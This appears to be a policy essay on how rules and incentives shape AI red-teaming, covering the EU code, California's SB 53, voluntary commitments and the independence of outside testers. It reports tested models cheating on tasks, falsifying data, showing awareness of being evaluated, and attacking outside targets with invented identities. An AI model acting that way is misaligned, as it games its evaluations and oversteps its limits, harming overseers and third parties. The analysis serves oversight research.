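President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training the largest models, those that used more than 10^26 computing operations, to give the federal government the results of their red-team tests. But it did not require them to run any tests, so a company that feared what a test might show had another reason not to run one.

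The order also imposed the duty to report before anyone had settled what a good test was, and left that question to the standards agency NIST. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) records a workshop held in February 2024, while NIST was still working on it. Hoda Heidari, a professor at the university, said it was still unclear what role red teaming could play in regulation. One industry speaker wanted legislation to define the practice and set a rigorous standard for it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before reporting had become routine.

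### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A code of practice gives the details, and developers may sign it to show how they comply. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, deals more with the quality of testing than any of the other rules compared here.

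Companies that sign the chapter promise to test for known risks and to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, with red teaming as one suggested method. Testers should get enough time, staff and computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks. OpenAI's final tests of GPT-4o reportedly took one week.

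The chapter also addresses some of the pressures inside a company by saying that at least one senior executive should monitor these risks without also being in charge of research or products. This is close to the "top cover" that the Defense Science Board recommended for military red teams. Before release, the company has to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and how it decided to go ahead. The report must contain all relevant results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Random selection makes it harder for the company to show the regulator only the model's good behaviour, although five samples is very few.

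The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. It may also skip some of the work if a new model is as safe as one it has already assessed, which avoids pointless repetition but gives the company a reason to judge the two models similar. The chapter covers only "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, so it does not apply to a shop's chatbot that insults customers. Every signatory has to examine four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and mass manipulation.

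Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that following the code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The incentive to sign is convenience, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) expects signatories to face fewer audits and simpler requests for information, while other developers will have to prove compliance by their own means. If signing brings lighter scrutiny, much depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to notice a thin report. The independent experts who led the drafting wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that its staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the office's powers to demand information or order a recall were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so these powers have had little time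 to change anyone's behaviour.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) holds companies to their own safety commitments. It covers developers of the largest models, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments whenever they release a new model. A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

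The law lets developers choose their own tests. They must describe in a framework how they set danger thresholds and use outside assessors, but the law does not prescribe a number of testing days or a kind of attack. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer, including when a company breaks its own framework. Penalising broken commitments can discourage companies from making specific ones. A company that promises 20 days of testing and delivers 15 has broken the law, but it might have complied with only 5 days if it had promised "appropriate" testing.

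According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the law would have required annual third-party audits, but only from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

In 2024, a committee analysis of an earlier bill quoted an open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees warned that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. SB 53's strongest provisions protect staff. Developers may not punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and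 pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protection would cover many red teamers at frontier developers, but it has gaps. It does not cover a warning about racist output, however well founded, because that is not a catastrophic risk. It mentions only employees, so it may not cover contractors. It also does not list journalists or independent researchers among the people an employee may tell. The three dismissed OpenAI employees attributed their treatment partly to their outspokenness and their work with outside researchers, and SB 53 would protect such conduct only if it included a report to someone on the list.

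### The federal framework of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but that same month the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that developers now face a licensing system in practice.

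Government testers' bonuses do not depend on the launch, and a developer that has seen a rival lose a product has good reason to cooperate. But in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. A developer cannot prepare properly for a test without knowing its standard, and outsiders cannot judge whether the testing is any good.

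| Rule | Must the company test? | Quality of the test | Who receives the results | Staff who speak up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures and standard | Yes, if the service could shape public opinion | Minimum numbers of keywords and questions | The authorities | No specific protection |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | No | Left to later guidelines | The federal government | No specific protection |
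| EU code of practice | Yes, if it signs | Time, access, staff, computing power and open-ended tests | The AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | Non-retaliation is listed as one sign of a healthy culture |
| California's SB 53 | It must assess catastrophic risk, by methods it chooses | The company decides | The public, in summary | Legal protection and an anonymous channel |
| US framework of June 2026 | It may let the government test | Not public | The federal government | No known protection |

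### Scoring the promises made to the White House

Before most of these rules existed, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The first commitment was to red team major new models, internally and with independent experts. The companies were to pay significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological dangers, hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying, and social harms such as bias.

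Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the companies had kept their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, three of them on red teaming, and searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

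| Red-teaming indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red teaming | 7 |
| External red teaming | 8 |
| Tests covering all the promised risks | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

The companies scored an average of 35 per cent on red teaming, compared with 53 per cent across all the commitments. Six, including IBM, scored zero on red teaming. But all 16 had published what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Customers want to know what a product can do, and a company has much less to gain from describing how its product fails.

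The researchers counted only what companies chose to publish, so a low score does not prove that a company failed to test. Microsoft got one point out of three, for internal testing, despite having one of the oldest AI red teams in the industry. The promises were also loosely worded. For the first signatories, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built such a model might not have committed to any testing.

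The study also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign scored 69 per cent overall and the next eight 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fit the commitments. Nobody set up a way to monitor the promises. The commitments formally survived when Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but companies still face no penalty for ignoring them.

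### When a safety framework depends on rivals

Developers' safety frameworks are more precise than the White House commitments, and they can stop or slow a release, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6 Astra. But companies can rewrite their frameworks, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so with their competitors in mind.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has really changed, publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment, and judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer, to avoid a race to the bottom.

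OpenAI reasons that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if an equally dangerous model is available without them. This is sound when the two models are equivalent, but the clause lets the least careful serious competitor influence how careful OpenAI has to be. A standard of "more protective than the worst" is uncomfortably close to P3's second-least compliant company. The important difference is the public admission, since P3's strategy depended on nobody noticing.

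Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that in the same revision OpenAI had dropped an earlier commitment to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes. Further training can bring out abilities a model does not normally show, so a test without it may underestimate what a determined attacker could do.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and removed its policy's commitment to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards it might one day need were beyond what a single company could achieve. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it promised to publish regular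 reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases.

Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, read an early draft. He welcomed the openness but thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

The change directly weakens testers' position, because what happens after a bad result now depends more on persuasion. Anthropic can fairly reply that testers had no real power if it would have abandoned the promise under pressure. SB 53 does not prevent either kind of revision, but it requires a large developer to publish a changed framework within 30 days and justify the change.

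### Paperwork or leverage?

Critics of regulation often argue that it produces only documents, and the evidence for this is direct but narrow. P3 described aiming for the minimum, and P10 and P13 described testing that stayed within a list. All three worked in China, and each described one workplace. The White House scores also show that companies can make a public promise without ever showing whether they kept it. The scores are evidence against unmonitored promises, but they do not show what companies do when somebody checks.

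The opposite claim is that testers can cite a rule when they ask for more time. A junior tester who wants another two weeks would otherwise depend on her managers trusting her judgement. If the company has signed the EU code, she can say that four weeks is the recognised minimum and that the AI Office will read how long the test took. The company's lawyers may then support her, because her request has become a matter of compliance.

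P11's experience fits this claim, since Apple's standard put pressure on the product director as well as the testers. Ren and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that staff could advance fairness work by building it into reviews the company already had to do, such as privacy assessments. OpenAI's slowdown over GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a rule giving testers leverage. But OpenAI set that threshold itself, so the case is better evidence of what a precise rule can do than of what a law can do.

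There is even less evidence about the effects of legal protection for staff. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) credits Anthropic with renouncing contract terms that stop departing staff from criticising the company, and with endorsing SB 53. It found no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at Anthropic between the summer and November of 2025. This may mean that staff had nothing to report, managers dealt with their concerns, or people kept quiet. In the Chinese study, university researchers reported flaws directly to regulators, but testers in industry largely did not, because their employers wanted to avoid attention.

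A rule that lists banned words gives a tester leverage only over those words. A rule about the conditions of a test, such as time, access and a duty to report every result, helps her more because it doesn't specify what she should find. Such rules are harder to enforce because an inspector has to judge how good the testing was instead of counting questions.

No published study compares the same company's testing before and after a rule took effect, which would be the fairest way to tell whether rules make testing more thorough. California should provide some evidence starting in 2027, when the attorney general has to publish an annual summary of the reports that risk staff have made under SB 53, and the state's emergency office has to do the same for serious incidents. If there are many incidents and hardly any employees gave a warning beforehand, the anonymous reporting channels probably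 aren't working.

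## Outside testers whom the developer pays or admits

Outside testers should find it easier than employees to report bad news, because they lose no bonus when a launch slips and nobody at the developer can hold up their promotion. But they can't examine an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and many also need the developer's money. P7 and P8, the Chinese testers whose leaders wanted the defenders to win, were outsourced.

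Developers use outsiders partly for their skills. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to plan laboratory work, attack computers, deceive the people overseeing it and work alone on long tasks, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Outsiders also bring their own methods, whereas a company's staff may test a model using the same assumptions they made when designing it.

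Outside testers also offer credibility, because a favourable verdict reassures customers most when it comes from a tester with a reputation for independence. A developer therefore has reason both to protect that reputation and to want a mild report.

OpenAI distinguishes many of these assessments, which measure what a model can do, from red teaming in the narrow sense of attacking its safeguards. The people who do either kind of work depend on the developer for much the same things.

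### What the developer controls

The developer usually picks the tester and does not have to explain why it didn't invite someone back. It may also decide what is tested. Two participants told Ren and colleagues that the scope of their testing depended on what a client or their own organisation needed.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results. This promise covers the current contract, but a testing firm also thinks about the next one. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $100,000 on each test and normally has a 90 per cent chance of getting another contract after each one. It can expect nine more on average. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next contract alone to 60 per cent, the firm can expect only six more. The report has cost it $300,000 in expected profit, three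 times what it made on the test, even though the developer paid the fee in full. A vendor that also sells protection has the opposite motive, to write an alarming report, because that may bring it more business.

By default, OpenAI gives testers the models and information it intends for the public. When it thinks a test requires more, it may provide a version without safeguards or let testers read the model's written reasoning. The reasoning matters when a model may be underperforming on purpose, since a deliberate wrong answer can look like a mistake. The developer also decides when access begins, and a tester who gets the right version two days before the deadline can't test much.

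OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information, and testers need written approval before they publish research. One excerpt lets academic researchers publish results from versions that OpenAI has released to the public, and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. Before a launch, when a warning could still stop it, a tester generally can't share that warning with anyone outside OpenAI without permission.

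METR, the evaluation organisation, depends on developers even though it takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, 12 of which were partnerships with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. Developers also give METR free use of their models for research. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and was open to donations from some employees of AI companies. METR's page on the fundraising site Every.org, which refers to work from 2026, now rules out donations from employees of frontier developers.

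### What outsiders could and could not conclude

Three exercises from 2026 show how much the terms vary.

| | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo Research on GPT-6 Astra | METR on Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not stated in METR's summary | Three days | About seven weeks |
| Access | The final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | A near-final version, with visible reasoning on two of the days | The public report, unpublished evidence and a channel for questions to staff |
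| Payment | None, but METR receives free access | Not stated; OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors | None, but METR receives free access |
| Control over publication | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report | OpenAI normally requires approval | Anthropic could veto the review |

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours.

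METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded, plausibly, that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI, but also partly on other test scores that OpenAI, the company being tested, had shared.

METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check the report only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that drew on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The same approval requirement had applied when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had even less freedom in its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR had no right to disclose those findings outside the companies,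 and there was no formal expectation that they would affect a release.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A fault as rare as Astra's would have only about a 16 per cent chance of appearing in 100 runs. Fast access to the model therefore partly made up for the short testing period.

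Apollo's other problem, which working faster could not solve, was that Astra's reasoning at the highest reasoning setting showed awareness of being evaluated in about half the samples. Apollo couldn't compare this rate with GPT-5.6 Sol's because it had not had access to that model's reasoning. Given this awareness and the short test, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

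METR had described this difficulty in June. It took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, since a company that notices and reports such behaviour would probably notice worse behaviour too. But it said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought only deep access to a developer's internal systems could show whether this had happened. About ten weeks later, Astra misbehaved much less, and Apollo's three days were far too short for such an investigation.

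The AI Security Institute found a problem that had not shown up in the trap OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. The institute simulated hacking challenges in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked outside targets. In some cases it invented identities to win the trust of software developers and get malicious code accepted. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

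OpenAI published these unfavourable results in its own system card, along with the institute's warning that it did not yet know how much suspecting a simulation had affected Astra's behaviour.

A developer's own tests are sometimes harder than an outsider's. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI's own tests with human experts had produced working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The targets may have differed, but a reader who saw only Irregular's result would have underestimated the model.

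### The missing answer in Anthropic's survey

The clearest case of outsiders catching a developer's mistake concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it could.

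METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how Anthropic arrived at that result. Five employees at first gave less reassuring answers, and Anthropic followed up with them. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the answer options. The most reassuring was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have counted as evidence of low risk.

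METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result and published one review of the original report and another that assumed the correction.

Anthropic could have vetoed this criticism but did not remove a word. It had also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If no review had appeared, people would have known to ask why, which made the veto harder to use. The criticism did not end their relationship, and in September METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. Readers can't tell from published reviews how often developers block or soften criticism, because a blocked review may never become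 public.

Outsiders also led OpenAI to change one of its tests before the release of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had trained the models further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside groups could have repeated such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its method over several weeks instead. By OpenAI's account, it changed the training procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

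### Why developers restrict testers

Developers have good reasons for some of these restrictions. A tester may learn how a model works or when it will launch, which would be useful to a competitor. A detailed report on a biological or hacking test could also help a criminal. METR thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for secrets, and it takes precautions of its own. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

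Outside tests also caused real security incidents in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI (2026) described two of them. The AI Security Institute had given models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off some safeguards. It had not told the models exactly how they could use that access. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's model had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

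In the other incident, Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. A target's invented name happened to match a real website, and a model broke into that site.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also found that its models had reached three organisations' systems during 141,006 test runs, and blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access. Meta attributed an intrusion by one of its models to an error by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

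OpenAI responded that it would review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, isolates models and handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. These incidents justify stricter isolation, but they are a weaker argument for keeping tests inside the company, because OpenAI's own test had led to the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that would rather not grant access can also cite security as a respectable reason to refuse, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether security is the real reason.

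A developer's power to approve publication is easier to limit without endangering anyone. METR wants developers to be able only to redact sensitive passages, and it wants to be free to tell readers when they have done so. For an earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its report both with and without the redactions. A reviewer who has seen both versions can judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind.

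### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has run an experiment on how payment affects AI testers' reports, but economists have run one on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

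Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. They chose about half of the factories at random and changed the rules for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
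- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings in unannounced "back-checks", usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system, and towards the end of the experiment the researchers ran back-checks on a sample of them too. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a factory was within the limit in 29 per cent of their readings.

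The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so they had the most to fear from an honest report. Better auditing probably would have achieved much less if nobody had acted on the results.

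Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but this comparison was not randomised. They also thought the changes depended on one another. A higher fee without back-checks, for instance, might only have meant more money for a dishonest auditor. Two years was too short to learn whether the back-checkers would eventually start colluding with the auditors.

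### How far the lesson carries over to AI

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors report differently when the company under audit no longer chooses and pays them. The same approach is harder to apply to AI, mainly because of the back-checks. Two people can measure the same chimney in the same way ten days apart, but AI testers choose different tasks, tools and instructions. OpenAI and the AI Security Institute got very different results from Astra without either being dishonest, and METR got either 11 hours or more than 270 from the same set of runs. A bonus for agreeing with a second tester might even penalise a tester who had found something new.

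As a narrower back-check, a developer could save a copy of the tested version, and a second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's attacks on it. This would expose invented or exaggerated results, but not whether the first team had avoided a difficult subject.

The auditors in Gujarat were also making up numbers, and nothing comparable has come to light about the AI testers described here. With AI, the more likely danger is a narrow scope, a short test or a softly worded conclusion. Random assignment is also harder, because a group that knows viruses may be unable to test well for cyberattacks. An assigning body would need a separate list of testers for each subject. Central payment would do little for METR, which needs access more than fees.

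### Ways to make testers less dependent

| Remedy | What it takes away from the developer | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | The power to reward a mild report with more paid work | Donors fund METR, but OpenAI still offers to pay its assessors itself |
| Assignment by a third party | The choice of a lenient tester | Neither the EU code nor California's SB 53 requires it |
| Government institutes | Control over the tester's income | Britain and the United States both have one |
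| Bug bounties | The need for a personal invitation | OpenAI runs one for certain safety flaws |
| Legal protection for uninvited researchers | The threat of lawsuits and account bans | SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, not outside researchers |

Pooled funding and assigned testers work best together. If developers paid into a common fund but still chose who tested their models, testers would have nearly as much reason to please them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which at least lets the public see whom they choose.

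Government institutes already do some of what an assigning body would do. They don't need a developer's fees, and they can have expertise and secret information that private testers lack. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has evaluated OpenAI's models for dangers to national security and worked with the company to find and fix security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. But an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, or if the law or political pressure forces it to cooperate. Governments also have their own interests, such as helping a favoured domestic company or keeping a discovery secret.

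Bug bounties reverse the usual incentive, because the tester earns money only by finding a flaw. The company still decides which flaws qualify. In OpenAI's safety programme, an attack that hijacks a user's AI agent has to work at least 50 per cent of the time. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, even though a criminal who tried it on 1,000 users could expect to hijack about 100 agents. Bounties also do not pay for a careful search that finds nothing, although that result would help a company decide whether to launch.

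Uninvited researchers can choose their own subject and publish without a developer's approval, but they take a legal risk. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, which may break the rules for users. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of service and how they enforce them discourage such research even when it is done in good faith. They proposed that major developers commit to a legal and technical "safe harbor", promising not to take legal action against safety research in the public interest and protecting the researchers' accounts from suspension.

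A company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal who types the same request and later claims it was research. An independent body, such as a university, could vouch for researchers in advance and settle disputes about suspended accounts. If the developer vouched for researchers itself, it could favour friendly ones, as it can when hiring testers. Even with full protection, uninvited researchers would usually get only the public version, so most of their findings would come after the release decision.
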